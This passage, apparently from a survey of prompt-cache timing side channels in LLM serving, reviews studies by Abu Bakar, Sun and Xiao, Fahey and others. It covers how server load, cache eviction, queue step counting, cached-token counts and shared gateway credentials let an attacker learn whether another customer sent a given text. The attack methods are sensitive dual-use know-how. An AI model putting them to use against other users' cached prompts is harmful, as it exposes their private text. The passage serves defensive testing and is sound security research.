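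In Study 5, Abu Bakar ran 120 tests at eight levels of overlap to look for a threshold at which the signal fails. AUROC fell from 0.650 without workers to 0.531 at about 61% overlap, then recovered to 0.574 at full overlap. The best-fitting break was at zero overlap, with a confidence interval up to 0.11, so the signal did not hold steady up to some higher level of overlap and then suddenly fail. The partial recovery fits the idea that variation matters more than load. Requests that come and go change the server's state between two probes, whereas a constant stream slows both probes about equally.

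Abu Bakar counted the background requests active during each probe. The variance of that count, a measure of burstiness, had a correlation of −0.416 with d, compared with −0.106 for overlap. Burstiness therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in d, and overlap for about 1%. A model that does little more than separate the runs with workers from those without accounts for 54%, so the presence of any added load mattered more than burstiness. Burstiness is zero whenever there are no workers, so part of its correlation probably reflects that same contrast.

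Full overlap means that at least one added request was always running, not that the server was at full load. Study 5 used one or two workers, whereas a median of 39 to 53 requests were active at once when Sun and Xiao ran a server at half its capacity.

One figure in Study 5 is wrong. For a majority vote over nine pairs at full overlap, Abu Bakar's table lists a success rate of 0.600. That would be worse than the 0.655 listed for five pairs, which cannot happen when a single pair is right more often than not. With the measured rate of 0.584 for one pair, the paper's own formula gives

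P(at least 5 of 9 correct) = Σ C(9, i) × 0.584^i × 0.416^(9−i) for i = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.699,

and 0.699 is also the figure in the paper's discussion. An attacker who somehow obtained nine independent pairs would thus do considerably better under full overlap than the table suggests.

Study 7 repeated the comparison on other setups. With vLLM running across two GB10 machines, four workers reduced d from 3.42 to 0.51. The published statistics imply only five runs per condition, but the drop is large enough to be significant (p < 0.01). With four workers, d was still about as high as in Study 4 with none. On another single machine, d without workers was about 1.03, but Abu Bakar stopped the test under load when the server became unresponsive.

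The SGLang pilots are inconclusive. In both, d was slightly higher with workers than without, but neither difference was significant. SGLang also had to share its GPU with the live vLLM service, so the GPU was already busy in the quiet condition.

### The baseline moved by itself

Real users were still on the server in the condition without workers, so it was never idle. In that condition, mean d across the studies on the main machine was 1.13, 0.78, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25, although nobody changed a security setting between them. If the noise were normally distributed, a single guess would be right 71% of the time in the first study and 55% in the last.

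The highest of these values is 4.5 times the lowest. Adding two workers in Study 2 changed d by a factor of 3.7, so uncontrolled differences between studies affected d at least as much as the deliberate load did. Abu Bakar suggests real traffic as one explanation, since Study 5 ran later in the day than the earlier studies. Other differences between the studies may have contributed, and Study 4 had only four runs per condition.

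An operator who had tested this server only during the last of those studies would have judged it fairly safe, but the same test on the day of the first study would have led to a different conclusion. Abu Bakar warns against treating contention as a defence because the operator does not control it and it can disappear when demand falls.

### When the victim's text is gone

In Abu Bakar's trials, the cached probe repeated a text that had just been sent, so the server had little time to evict it. A real attacker may arrive minutes or hours after the victim. If the cache holds C tokens and discards the least recently used text first, an entry survives for roughly

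C ÷ (requests per second × new tokens per request)

after its last use. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of production traffic at a large cloud provider, gives an example for a seven-billion-parameter model. With five requests per second, each occupying 0.32% of the available GPU memory on average, the cache fills in 1/(5 × 0.0032), or about 62 seconds. Very long requests and large batches shorten this time.

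Cache entries last longer if the engine moves old ones to main memory instead of deleting them. In a typical server with eight GPUs, according to the same study, the main memory available to each GPU is nearly four times the GPU memory reserved for the cache. Using it would keep entries for about five minutes instead of one, or for most of an hour at a tenth of the request rate.

Eviction explains the best-known result on load, which comes from PromptPeek, an attack that rebuilds prompts token by token. Wu and colleagues simulated between one and 1,000 users. The attack recovered nearly entire prompts with up to 200 users, but much shorter text beyond that. Each user sent only 0.004 requests per second, so 200 users together sent 0.8 per second. At that rate, a noisy signal is unlikely to explain why the attack recovered less text.

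Wu and colleagues confirmed that memory mattered by holding the number of users at 200 and reducing the memory the server could use. The attack recovered shorter text once the server had less than 70 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes. The attacker's own requests also used up memory. Batches of 40 guesses worked best. Smaller batches needed more rounds, which gave other users' requests time to pile up, and larger batches filled the cache with useless guesses. On a model that stores its keys and values more compactly, the attack recovered all 153 role descriptions in full, compared with 120 on the original model.

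The limit of 200 users therefore applies to reconstruction. A membership test needs only one probe, so it can succeed at loads where PromptPeek would fail.

With the load at three quarters of the server's capacity, Sun and Xiao found the text already gone from the cache in 2% to 11% of the trials meant to be hits when the cache was about half full, and in 26% to 32% when it was 94% full. Their attack was least successful when the cache was fullest, not when requests were most frequent. On SGLang, under a load equal to half of vLLM's capacity, memory was nearly full and the probe found the text in only 3% to 17% of the trials meant to be hits.

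If the server has evicted the text in a share e of the hit trials, those trials look exactly like misses, so no attack of this kind can have a one-shot advantage above 1 − e. On that SGLang server the limit was 0.17, however precisely the attacker measured time.

Cache eviction makes only negative results less reliable, because text that someone sent earlier may no longer be cached. Timing noise casts doubt on both positive and negative results. The noise ends as soon as the traffic does, but evicted text stays out of the cache until someone sends it again.

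### Waiting for a quiet moment

A service is most exposed when a busy period gives way to a quiet one. Traffic blurs a probe's timing only while the probe is running, so this noise disappears when the busy period ends. Text cached during the busy period may still be there, because its eviction depends on all the traffic since it was last used.

If a victim sends a document to the server whose cache fills in 62 seconds at five requests per second, and traffic falls to a tenth of that rate 30 seconds later, the document stays cached for more than five minutes after the drop. By then, new requests have used about half of the space that must fill before the document is evicted, and the other half fills ten times more slowly. An attacker who had no chance during the busy period then has several minutes to probe. If the victim keeps using the document, each use renews its place in the cache, and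 it may stay there through the entire busy period.

Waiting for a quiet period suits an attacker who gets only one clean reading of each text. They can first judge the load by sending unrelated text of a known length and timing the answer. Sun and Xiao examined this strategy in an exploratory analysis of their results at three quarters of capacity, where the attacker read the cache from requests queued around the probe. The advantage was between 0.66 and 0.98, and would have been between 0.98 and 1.00 if the attacker had probed only after an earlier long request came back quickly.

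Keeping a text for a long time lets an attacker wait until load is lowest, but customers get most of the benefit within minutes. On the platform studied in *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), 99% of repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within 15 minutes of the previous one. A text kept overnight will therefore rarely save that user any work.

### How load varies on real services

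Most published records of LLM traffic contain regular quiet periods. Nixon and colleagues analysed 6.12 billion requests from the year to April 2026 and found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production workloads at Alibaba, found peaks in the afternoon and sharp drops in the early morning.

Other quiet periods are much shorter than a night. *DualScale* (2026) divides a week of traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud into windows of different lengths and compares how much the request rate varied between windows of each length. The rate varied more from moment to moment than from hour to hour. Its normalised variance was 1.4 for the shortest windows, a tenth of a second long, and about 0.7 for windows of 1,000 to 10,000 seconds, where it reflects the daily cycle.

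A service with customers all over the world may not get much quieter at night. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests on a global marketplace for models and found no pronounced daily cycle in total volume. Second-to-second fluctuations, however, were smallest around midday and largest late at night, when sporadic requests made up more of the traffic. The busiest 5% of seconds carried at least 9.5% of an hour's requests, and up to 18% for small models.

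Less popular models are often idle in the middle of the day. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied traffic to many models hosted by the same provider. On the Novita AI platform, a model was idle more than 70% of the time on average. Across all the traces, many models had between 40 and 100 idle intervals an hour, or one every 36 to 90 seconds, so even a five-minute retention period would contain several. Requests for other models may still disturb the timing if they run on the same GPU.

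A service's average load can also overstate the noise a probe encounters. On the busiest day that Nixon and colleagues examined for one popular model, most instances stayed busy, but a few became quiet around midday. The platform's router shortlists the few least loaded instances, then picks the one with the longest expected cached match. This helps customers avoid queues, but it also steers an attacker's probe away from the noisiest machines.

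Load also affects where the victim's text is stored. The router kept a heavy user's requests mostly on one instance in quiet periods but spread them over many in busy periods, when each instance could end up with its own copy of the text. These copies give a probe more places where it could hit, but they also take up memory and push out other text sooner.

### Choosing the background traffic for a test

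Servers with the same average request rate can differ widely in how often they are quiet. Suppose a server receives an average of 2.5 requests per second. If requests arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the probability that a two-second stretch contains no arrivals is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the traffic instead alternates between minutes with 4.5 requests per second and minutes with 0.5, the average rate is the same, but 18% of two-second stretches contain no arrivals. An attacker who can wait would find the second server much easier to attack, though a test report might describe both the same way.

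| Background traffic | What it is good for | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (idle server) | Measuring the saving itself, and what an attacker gets at the quietest time | Overstates success during busy periods |
| Synthetic, at a constant or Poisson rate | Isolating the effect of the request rate | Has fewer lulls and bursts than most real traffic |
| Synthetic, from a fixed number of workers | Adding load to a live server in a repeatable way | Never has more added requests at once than there are workers |
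| Replayed from a recorded trace | Realistic timing and lengths that others can repeat | Depends on the trace and on the text filled into it |
| Live users | The conditions an attacker would face that day | The tester cannot control or repeat it |

Replayed traffic is usually the best compromise, but the results depend on the trace. *JS²* (2026), a paper on scheduling for AI agents, compares two public traces. An Azure trace averages 152 requests per minute and alternates between quiet periods and sharp spikes. The Qwen-Bailian trace averages 359, peaks at 488 and stays busy for most of its length. A test that replays only Qwen-Bailian would give the attacker few quiet periods and could make a server look safer than it is.

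Sun and Xiao used two other records. One is an Azure trace that Microsoft collected from two services on Saturday, 11 November 2023. The other is the six busiest hours of *BurstGPT* (2024), a dataset of traffic to OpenAI's models on Azure. Rates in those hours ranged from 0.86 to 5.84 requests per second. Choosing the busiest hours makes their results harder to dismiss, because the attacker could not rely on quiet periods.

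If a trace records only arrival times and lengths, the tester has to supply the text. If every background prompt is random, none of them hits the cache. On the platform Nixon and colleagues studied, many requests took nearly their entire prompt from an earlier request. Random background text therefore makes the server compute more and fill its cache faster than real traffic with the same lengths, so the test may understate the leak. Repeating some prompt openings within each simulated user's requests would bring the test closer to real use.

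Evaluations should state the request rate as a share of the server's capacity, since three requests per second may be half the capacity of one machine and a small fraction of another's. They should also report the number of running requests and how full the cache is, because Sun and Xiao's results at three quarters of capacity depended more on the cache than on the rate. Live tests need repeating at different hours and on different days. Abu Bakar's baseline moved so much between studies that a single session, even one with hundreds of probes, would have measured mainly the traffic at that time.

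## What a busy server still reveals through its queue

Traffic that obscures the probe's own response time also keeps requests queued, and a cache hit shortens the wait for every request behind it. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao therefore observed the attacker's other requests in the same queue. They could tell from those requests, with very few errors, whether a text was cached, even at loads where the probe's response time revealed almost nothing.

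### How one hit shortens many waits

Suppose an engine can process four units of prompt per step and takes requests in order of arrival. Requests A to G need two units each. The probe arrives between B and C and consists of the text under test followed by two units of new text. The table shows what the engine processes in each step if the text under test is cached and if it is not.

| Step | Text cached | Two-unit text, not cached | Four-unit text, not cached |
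|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | End of probe, C | Text, end of probe | Text |
| 3 | D, E | C, D | End of probe, C |
| 4 | F, G | E, F | D, E |
| 5 | | G | F, G |

If the engine has to compute the four-unit text, that takes a whole step and delays everything behind it by one step. A cache hit avoids that step, so C, D, E, F and G each finish one step earlier. Sun and Xiao describe the saving as copied to the waiting requests, not divided among them.

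The two-unit text is harder to catch in a test that times the probe. The probe finishes in step 2 whether or not its text is cached, because C takes the free room after a hit. But C, E and G still finish one step later after a miss than after a hit, while D and F finish in the same step either way.

Real engines show the same pattern. On an idle vLLM server with an eight-billion-parameter model and an L40S GPU, a hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Even a hit on a single 16-token block could move most of the requests behind it by a full step, about 156 milliseconds, when the step boundaries fell in the right places. In that case, timing the probe gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the later requests gave 0.987. In a related test on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the probe itself came back 1.4 to 4.4 milliseconds sooner after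 a miss than after a hit. Sun and Xiao have not isolated the reasons.

The effect also extends to customers whose answers are already being generated, because their next token takes longer when the same step includes uncached text. Sun and Xiao timed 16 such answers and found that the next six tokens arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner when the probe hit the cache, for texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens. In SGLang, which does not mix prefill and decoding in one step, waiting requests also saved time.

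A short proof in *Isonomy* explains how long the difference lasts. Sun and Xiao consider a server that handles one request at a time in order of arrival and never rests while work is waiting. If a miss adds b milliseconds of work, a request that arrives later waits longer by

b − (time the server would otherwise have been idle since then),

until this reaches zero. A hit on 4,096 tokens saves about 300 milliseconds on an L40S. If the server would have been idle for 100 milliseconds in the meantime, the next request waits 200 milliseconds longer after a miss than after a hit. If it would not have been idle at all, the full 300 milliseconds remain. Load makes any single response time harder to interpret, but it also keeps this difference from fading.

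*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), like *Where the Savings Go*, infers a server's state from a client's own requests. It reports that the time between tokens in the client's answers tracks how full the server's KV cache is. This signal too held up under concurrent use: with four or more requests running at once, a linear fit explained over 90% of the variation. It reveals clients' combined memory use, which is much less sensitive than whether somebody has sent a particular text.

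### Counting steps instead of milliseconds

On a busy server, a request that hits the cache can still get a slow response if it waits behind another user's long prompt. Step counting avoids mistaking such a hit for a miss by comparing requests that wait in the same queue at almost the same time.

Requests that complete their prefill in the same step receive their first tokens together, so an attacker with several requests in the queue sees the responses arrive in clusters, one per step. If B and C in the table belong to the attacker, C's response arrives one step after B's when the four-unit text is cached and two steps after when it is not. If other customers' prompts delay the entire queue by 400 milliseconds, both responses arrive 400 milliseconds late, but the number of steps between them is unchanged. The probe's own response time would include the whole delay, which is longer than the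 step the attacker is trying to detect.

The clusters are easy to tell apart if the connection is good. Responses from the same step reached clients on another machine within 0.1 milliseconds of each other at the median and 0.7 at the 99th percentile, while full steps were about 156 milliseconds apart. In Sun and Xiao's worst-case analysis, the count stays correct if timestamps are off by no more than a quarter of a step, or 38 milliseconds.

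Counting steps up to one particular request may not be enough for texts shorter than a step, as D and F in the table show. The attacker then has to find where the boundary between two steps falls among their own requests. This takes more requests, and they have to be short compared with the text. Sun and Xiao used up to 176 requests for one reading, each with a single output token.

The reading also depends on what else happens during a short window around the probe. If another customer's request enters the queue then, the attacker can mistake the added work for an uncached text. A scheduler that lets some requests jump ahead would also distort the count. The server needs enough free memory and capacity to admit the attacker's requests, and the victim's text must still be in the cache. Only a few running answers may end during the reading, because each one uses a token of every step's budget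 and makes room for more prompt text when it ends. Sun and Xiao prove that the reading is always correct when these conditions hold and the attacker's requests are suitably designed.

With Poisson arrivals, a 0.1-second window is clear of other requests 80% of the time at 2.27 requests per second and 37% of the time at 10. If a share q of windows is clear and the other conditions hold, the advantage is at least 2q − 1. This lower bound is 0.6 at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it is negative and so provides no guarantee.

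Most interruptions did not spoil the reading. An interrupting request is mainly a problem if it is about as long as the text under test, because its computation then looks like that of the missing prefix. Sun and Xiao reanalyzed their trials with 1,024-token texts and found that requests of roughly that length spoiled 24 of the 44 readings they interrupted, while all other requests spoiled only 3 of 180. In a separate series with light traffic, texts of 4,096 tokens remained readable without error at up to 80 requests per second, though each setting had at most 25 trials per case.

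Two servers running at half capacity can present an attacker with very different conditions. One may be handling two long requests per second and the other 40 short ones. A test report should therefore give arrivals per second as well as the share of capacity in use.

### Two readings of the same server

Sun and Xiao tested the method under realistic load by replaying the conversation part of the 2023 Azure trace on one vLLM instance, with the recorded prompt and answer lengths. The server ran Llama-3.1-8B on an L40S with vLLM's default scheduler. The trace just saturated this server at its original speed, so they slowed it to a quarter, half or three quarters of that speed. At half speed, 2.27 to 2.93 requests arrived per second.

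Each trial followed the two-world design with fresh random text, and the attacker took a single reading. In the first of three runs, the attacker's advantage on 256-token texts was only 0.50 on the server without other traffic, compared with 0.87 at a quarter of capacity and 0.94 at half. The method had a weakness, because the last step of the reading could be so short that its responses merged with those of the step before. Other customers' requests tended to fill that step, so the attack worked better on the busier server.

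Sun and Xiao corrected the design, then froze it before collecting the second run's data. The third run repeated it with the same parameters and new random seeds. These precautions matter because a method with so many adjustable parts could easily be tuned to one recording. With no load and with loads up to half of capacity, both runs gave an advantage of 0.98 to 1.00 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Each combination of length and load had only 37 to 66 trials per case, but errors were so few that the uncertainty is small, with the lower ends of the 90% intervals all at 0.94 or above.

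| Model and text | Load | From the queue | From the probe's own TTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 tokens | Quarter and half | 0.98 to 1.00 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 tokens | Quarter and half | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,024 tokens | Up to half | 0.95 to 1.00 | At most 0.06 |

At 1,024 tokens, an attacker who timed the probe on the Llama server would have been right at most 60% of the time, while one who read the queue would have been right at least 99% of the time. These two measurements came from separate trials, but Sun and Xiao tested the probe's timing under the more favourable setup. At 4,096 tokens, both measurements came from the same trials.

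The advantage was again 0.98 to 1.00 with the six busiest hours of BurstGPT as background traffic, so the result did not depend on one recording. Counting steps also worked on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, although Sun and Xiao's proofs do not cover such models. On SGLang, the advantage was 0.96 to 1.00 for texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, both on an idle server and at a load of a quarter of vLLM's capacity.

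These figures are consistent with the contention studies, which timed only the probe. At 1,024 tokens, Sun and Xiao's measurements of the probe were about as weak as Abu Bakar's under added load. In the Azure replay, the same server under the same load was nearly unreadable through one observable and almost perfectly readable through the other, so the gap need not come from differences in hardware or traffic.

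Step counting is also less affected by changes in the server's state between two probes, because the requests it compares wait in the queue together. Nobody has tried step counting on Abu Bakar's server. That study recorded when requests started and ended but no events inside the scheduler, so its data cannot show whether the window conditions would have held there.

### Where the reading fails

At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across the three runs. It was lowest in the run where a nearly full cache had already evicted the victim's text in many trials. At 90% of capacity and above, the attacker's requests and everyone else's together overloaded the server.

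The attacker's own requests contribute to this failure. Those sent ahead of the probe took up about 12,000 tokens of cache even on the L40S, and much more on larger models. The next table shows the advantage on other hardware.

| Model and hardware | Text | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 16,384 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
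| Llama-3.1-70B, two RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two servers with one RTX PRO 6000 each | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two servers with one RTX PRO 6000 each | 16,384 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

On the H100 at half capacity, the probe found the shorter text in the cache in 85% of hit trials, so no attack could have exceeded the measured 0.85. For the longer text the figure was 77%, and the reading itself must have caused some of the loss. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the attacker's own 60,000 to 80,000 tokens overloaded the server and evicted the victim's text in 37% to 54% of hit trials.

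A shortage of memory protected the 70B model at half load, so the results don't show that large models are safe at that load in general. An operator could remove this protection by adding GPUs or guaranteeing customers a longer retention period. At a quarter of capacity, the timing side channel worked almost perfectly on the same model.

The token budget per step limits how short a text the attacker can detect. In the table of steps at the start of this section, the two-unit text changed the step of half the requests behind it. If each step held 16 units instead of four, it would change the step of only one request in eight. The attacker needs enough requests to fill whole steps, yet each must be short enough to show where the boundary lies. The number of requests needed grows roughly in proportion to the budget divided by the length of the text, and the engine limits how many requests a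 step can hold. With a budget of 2,048 tokens on the L40S, Sun and Xiao calculate that no choice of requests would satisfy their proof for texts shorter than about 34 tokens under load, so single blocks are readable only on an idle engine.

Default budgets differ widely. vLLM's default ranges from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, depending on the GPU's memory. The llama.cpp server uses 2,048, and DeepSpeed-FastGen, another serving engine, uses 768. NVIDIA's *Tuning Max Batch Size and Max Num Tokens* gives a default of 8,192 for the company's TensorRT-LLM engine. It also recommends that operators try several values, so a production server may well use a different one.

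On the RTX PRO 6000, where vLLM's default budget is 8,192, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was only 0.14 to 0.45. On the H100, which has the same default, the requests designed for the L40S revealed no step boundary. This is weak evidence that a large budget protects texts of that length, because Sun and Xiao reused requests designed for a smaller budget and did not search for the best design, although they argue that longer requests would not have helped. A larger budget also makes each full step longer, so answers in progress receive their tokens less often. A result obtained at one budget therefore does not carry over to another.

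These results all concern membership. Under load, Sun and Xiao's proof does not extend to reconstructing a prompt block by block, and they did not attempt to reconstruct one token by token. Reconstruction needs many readings, and each would put more pressure on the cache.

The most important limit is that a test of real services found no such signal. In *Isonomy*, published the same month, Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs can detect each other's load. They sent a request with a prompt of either 64 tokens or roughly 100,000 tokens or more, and timed short requests that they sent around it. The long prompt was obvious from its own response time, with an advantage of 0.997 on Anthropic, 0.793 on OpenAI and 0.992 on Gemini. The short requests sent just after it gave advantages of −0.004, −0.010 and −0.010, all within the noise.

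A cache hit should be even harder to notice, since it usually changes the server's work by less than such a prompt does. If so, the measurements imply that the advantage in detecting a hit from one neighbouring request is at most 0.074. Sun and Xiao point out that in the earlier attack, the requests ran on the same instance as the probe, the queue was quiet, and the timing was precise enough to separate individual steps. On Anthropic's service, requests sent together came back in nearly random order, with a spread of 100 to 190 milliseconds. The test covered one small model per provider, over one or more days, and only the routes and statistics they tried. It is still the best evidence so far that information leaked by an engine in a laboratory may not reach the customers of a large service.

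### What a test of the probe's TTFT leaves out

A test that reports only the probe's TTFT covers only an attacker who times one response at a time. An advantage near zero on a busy server means that this attacker would fail at that load, but the server may still reveal its cache hits through the queue. On the L40S at half of capacity, the advantage from the probe's TTFT was also near zero, while the advantage from the queue was 0.98 or more.

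The gap is widest for defences that delay the response to a hit until a miss would have been ready. Such a defence could eliminate the difference in the probe's TTFT, and so score perfectly on a TTFT test, without changing when any other request finishes.

Operators can check for the copied saving without running the attack. *Isonomy* includes a test program that runs the same arrivals through the scheduler twice, with and without one request's cache hit, and compares the step in which each request receives its first token. The simulated step times depend only on the shape of the batch, so there is no noise to average out. Sun and Xiao use the program to check a defence, but on an unprotected engine the same comparison would show which requests' first tokens move and by how many steps. It would not show whether a customer could detect the change from outside.

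Answering that question requires measuring response times on the deployed service. The method Sun and Xiao used on the commercial APIs is suitable because it needs only the tester's own accounts and random text. The long prompt's own response time is the positive control. If the long prompt shows up in its own response time but has no visible effect on neighbouring requests, the report should still state which routes the requests took, how many trials there were and how small an effect the test could have detected.

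## Who shares the cache and where the attacker sits

An attacker can use precise timing only if their probe can reach the victim's cached text. Papers often call an attacker with this access "co-located" with the victim, but the term covers several arrangements, from working in the same data centre to using the same account, and only some of them matter for this leak.

### What attacker and victim have to share

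| Shared | Necessary for a hit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Always | A probe can only hit text it can reach |
| Serving instance | Only if each instance has its own cache | Some services let several instances draw on one common store |
| Physical GPU | No | Two engines on one GPU have separate caches, and a large model spreads one cache over several GPUs |
| Data-centre region | For the requests, if the provider keeps caches within a region | The attacker's own computer can be anywhere |
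| Customer account | Only if the provider separates caches by account | Below that boundary, users share by default |

Sharing a GPU without sharing a cache only adds noise to the timings. On Abu Bakar's machine, for example, SGLang and vLLM competed for one GPU, but neither could reuse the other's cached text. The victim and the attacker don't have to be active at the same time. Being close to the server gives the attacker cleaner timings but no access to additional text.

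*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes each cache lookup by the values the service selects for it, including the credential under which the request reaches the provider, an optional namespace (a label that subdivides the cache), the model and the route. A probe finds the victim's text only if its values match those under which the victim's request stored that text.

### From global caches to separate accounts

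In late 2024, an attacker often needed only an ordinary account to share a cache with a provider's other customers. Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers that September and October, distinguishing caches that serve a single user, a whole organisation or every customer. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of those, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache. At least five providers changed their services after the researchers notified them, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest. The count of eight was probably too low even then, because timing had failed to reveal DeepSeek's cache.

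Providers now document narrower boundaries. The table draws on the current documentation of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, and on *KeyPooling* for Google.

| Service | Who shares a cache | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organisation, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price |
| OpenAI, earlier models | The same | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
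| OpenAI models on Azure | One subscription | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
| Claude on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by each use |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Google Cloud | One organisation | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by each use |
| Google Gemini | One project | For caches that customers create explicitly, a period they set |

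These boundaries are not equivalent. According to *KeyPooling*, projects within an OpenAI organisation share a cache. Anthropic separates caches by workspace. An earlier version of its *Prompt caching* says this began on 5 February 2026, and that all workspaces in an organisation shared one cache before then. The same Claude model therefore has a wider cache boundary on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own API.

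On its serverless service, Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account and names timing attacks as a reason. On a dedicated deployment, which runs a model for one customer, all requests share a cache by default. If that customer runs an application for many companies, those companies share the cache unless the application sends an isolation key with each request.

Some entries also last longer than they used to. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it removed every entry within an hour of its last use. If a customer now pays for 12 hours, text cached in the afternoon may still be there at night, when an attacker is more likely to find a quiet server. OpenAI may keep entries longer than the stated minimum, so a tester can't assume that text is gone once that time has passed.

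### Token counts as a second signal

With each response, OpenAI and Anthropic report how many prompt tokens came from the cache, and Fireworks puts the number in a response header. Unlike response time, this count shows a cache hit regardless of server load or the attacker's distance from the server.

A sufficiently precise count can also help an attacker reconstruct text. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with one of xAI's Grok models on a commercial relay, a service that forwards requests to a model provider. On that route, the count could rise by a single token when a guess was right. The attacker recovered an eight-word sequence without error, choosing each word from four candidates. This took 258 requests, including a full repeat without the victim as a control. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. The researchers found no route stable enough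 for recovering arbitrary text.

OpenAI rounds the count of cached tokens down to a multiple of 128 for its older models. For newer ones, it reports an exact count, but only up to a breakpoint, a position in the prompt where the service may save or reuse text. Guessing one more token correctly usually doesn't change either count.

The reported count of cached tokens may also differ from what the hardware did. OpenAI defines cached tokens as billed reads and warns that the minimum cache lifetime governs the price but does not guarantee that the server reuses stored data or responds faster. This matters when an operator uses OpenAI's optional cache key to separate the users of one application. OpenAI recommends the key against "cache-hit probing across users" and says it separates both cache reuse and accounting. If it separated only the accounting, one user's count would include no hits on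 another user's text, but the response could still arrive sooner. A test of these keys therefore needs timings as well as counts.

### CacheProbe: one gateway, many customers

Many customers reach models through a gateway, which accepts requests under its own accounts and forwards them to providers. If it forwards them all under its own credentials, the provider sees a single customer, and all the gateway's customers share a cache limited to one organisation.

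In *CacheProbe*, Fahey tested this on the gateway OpenRouter between 12 November and 8 December 2025, with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Requests took three routes: directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with its own credentials, and through OpenRouter with customers' provider keys. On each route, the victim and attacker shared an account in one test and had separate accounts in another. Each test used 250 pairs of hit and miss probes. The hit probes shared 3,891 of their 4,096 tokens with the victim's prompt. The table shows the results for separate accounts.

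| Provider | Route | p-value from timing | Hits in the usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Direct | 0.0083 | None |
| Groq | OpenRouter's credentials | 0.0017 | 100% |
| Groq | Customers' own keys | 0.69 | None |
| Fireworks | Direct | 0.61 | None |
| Fireworks | OpenRouter's credentials | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | None |
| Fireworks | Customers' own keys | 0.61 | None |
| OpenAI | Direct | 0.69 | None |
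| OpenAI | OpenRouter's credentials | 0.61 | 4.8% |
| OpenAI | Customers' own keys | 0.16 | None |

Fahey found no sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. (The paper's text gives the p-values for these tests as 0.13 to 0.69, which omits the 0.0083 for Groq, but that value is also far above the significance level of 10⁻⁸.) Accounts shared a cache at all three providers when requests used OpenRouter's credentials, but not when they used the customers' own keys.

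The OpenAI result is the weakest of the three. The hit rate of 4.8%, or about 12 of 250 requests, falls well short of Fahey's criterion for detection, which requires reported hits on more than half of the requests. But two random prompts of this length can't match by accident, so even a few hits show that the accounts were not fully separate. Within a single OpenRouter account, more than half of the requests did hit. Something on the route probably kept the two accounts from sharing cache entries most of the time, but the experiment does not show what.

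The Groq result shows the risk of relying on timing alone. The usage data showed hits throughout, but the timing test was not significant. Its p-value corresponds to a one-shot advantage of about 0.17 at the best threshold for those data. The same calculation gives about 0.15 for the direct test, where the usage data showed no hits. Response times could hardly distinguish a cache that was always shared from one that was never shared. More samples would not necessarily have helped, because a spurious difference of 0.15 would eventually become significant too.

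A tester who had only the timing result might have wrongly reported that the gateway isolated its Groq customers. With Fireworks, the timing test detected sharing, but a tester who had only the usage data could have missed it because the data contained no counts. Fahey writes that Fireworks does not report them, but its current documentation lists a response header for them, so testers should check the headers as well as the body of the response.

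### Where customers lose their separate identities

Fahey blames the shared credentials. That is plausible, but Sun and colleagues point out that customers who supply their own keys may also get a different route, scheduler and pool of capacity. *KeyPooling* separates these causes with a test of four requests:

1. Customer A sends a new random text.
2. Customer B sends the same text.
3. Customer A sends it again.
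4. Customer B sends an unrelated text.

Cached-token counts of 0, h, h, 0, where h is the length of the reused text, show that B could read what A had cached. Counts of 0, 0, h, 0 show that A's and B's caches were separate on that route at that time. If the count for A's second request is also 0, the cache may not have worked, and the test is inconclusive.

At one provider, the researchers varied the credential and the namespace independently over 15 trials in random order. When A and B used the same credential and the same namespace, B read A's text in all five trials. When either setting differed, B read it in none of five. A gateway that puts its customers under one credential and one namespace therefore removes the separation between them, at least at that provider.

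Cache sharing between customers of a gateway seems to be common. None of the five open-source gateways that Sun and colleagues ran ties each customer to a separate provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one read the other's cached text, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, they selected 28 popular models from one week's rankings in the summer of 2026. They found sharing between accounts on at least one route for 12 models and no sharing for one. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested. All the tests used the same pair of accounts, so the figures do not measure what proportion of customers or requests this affects.

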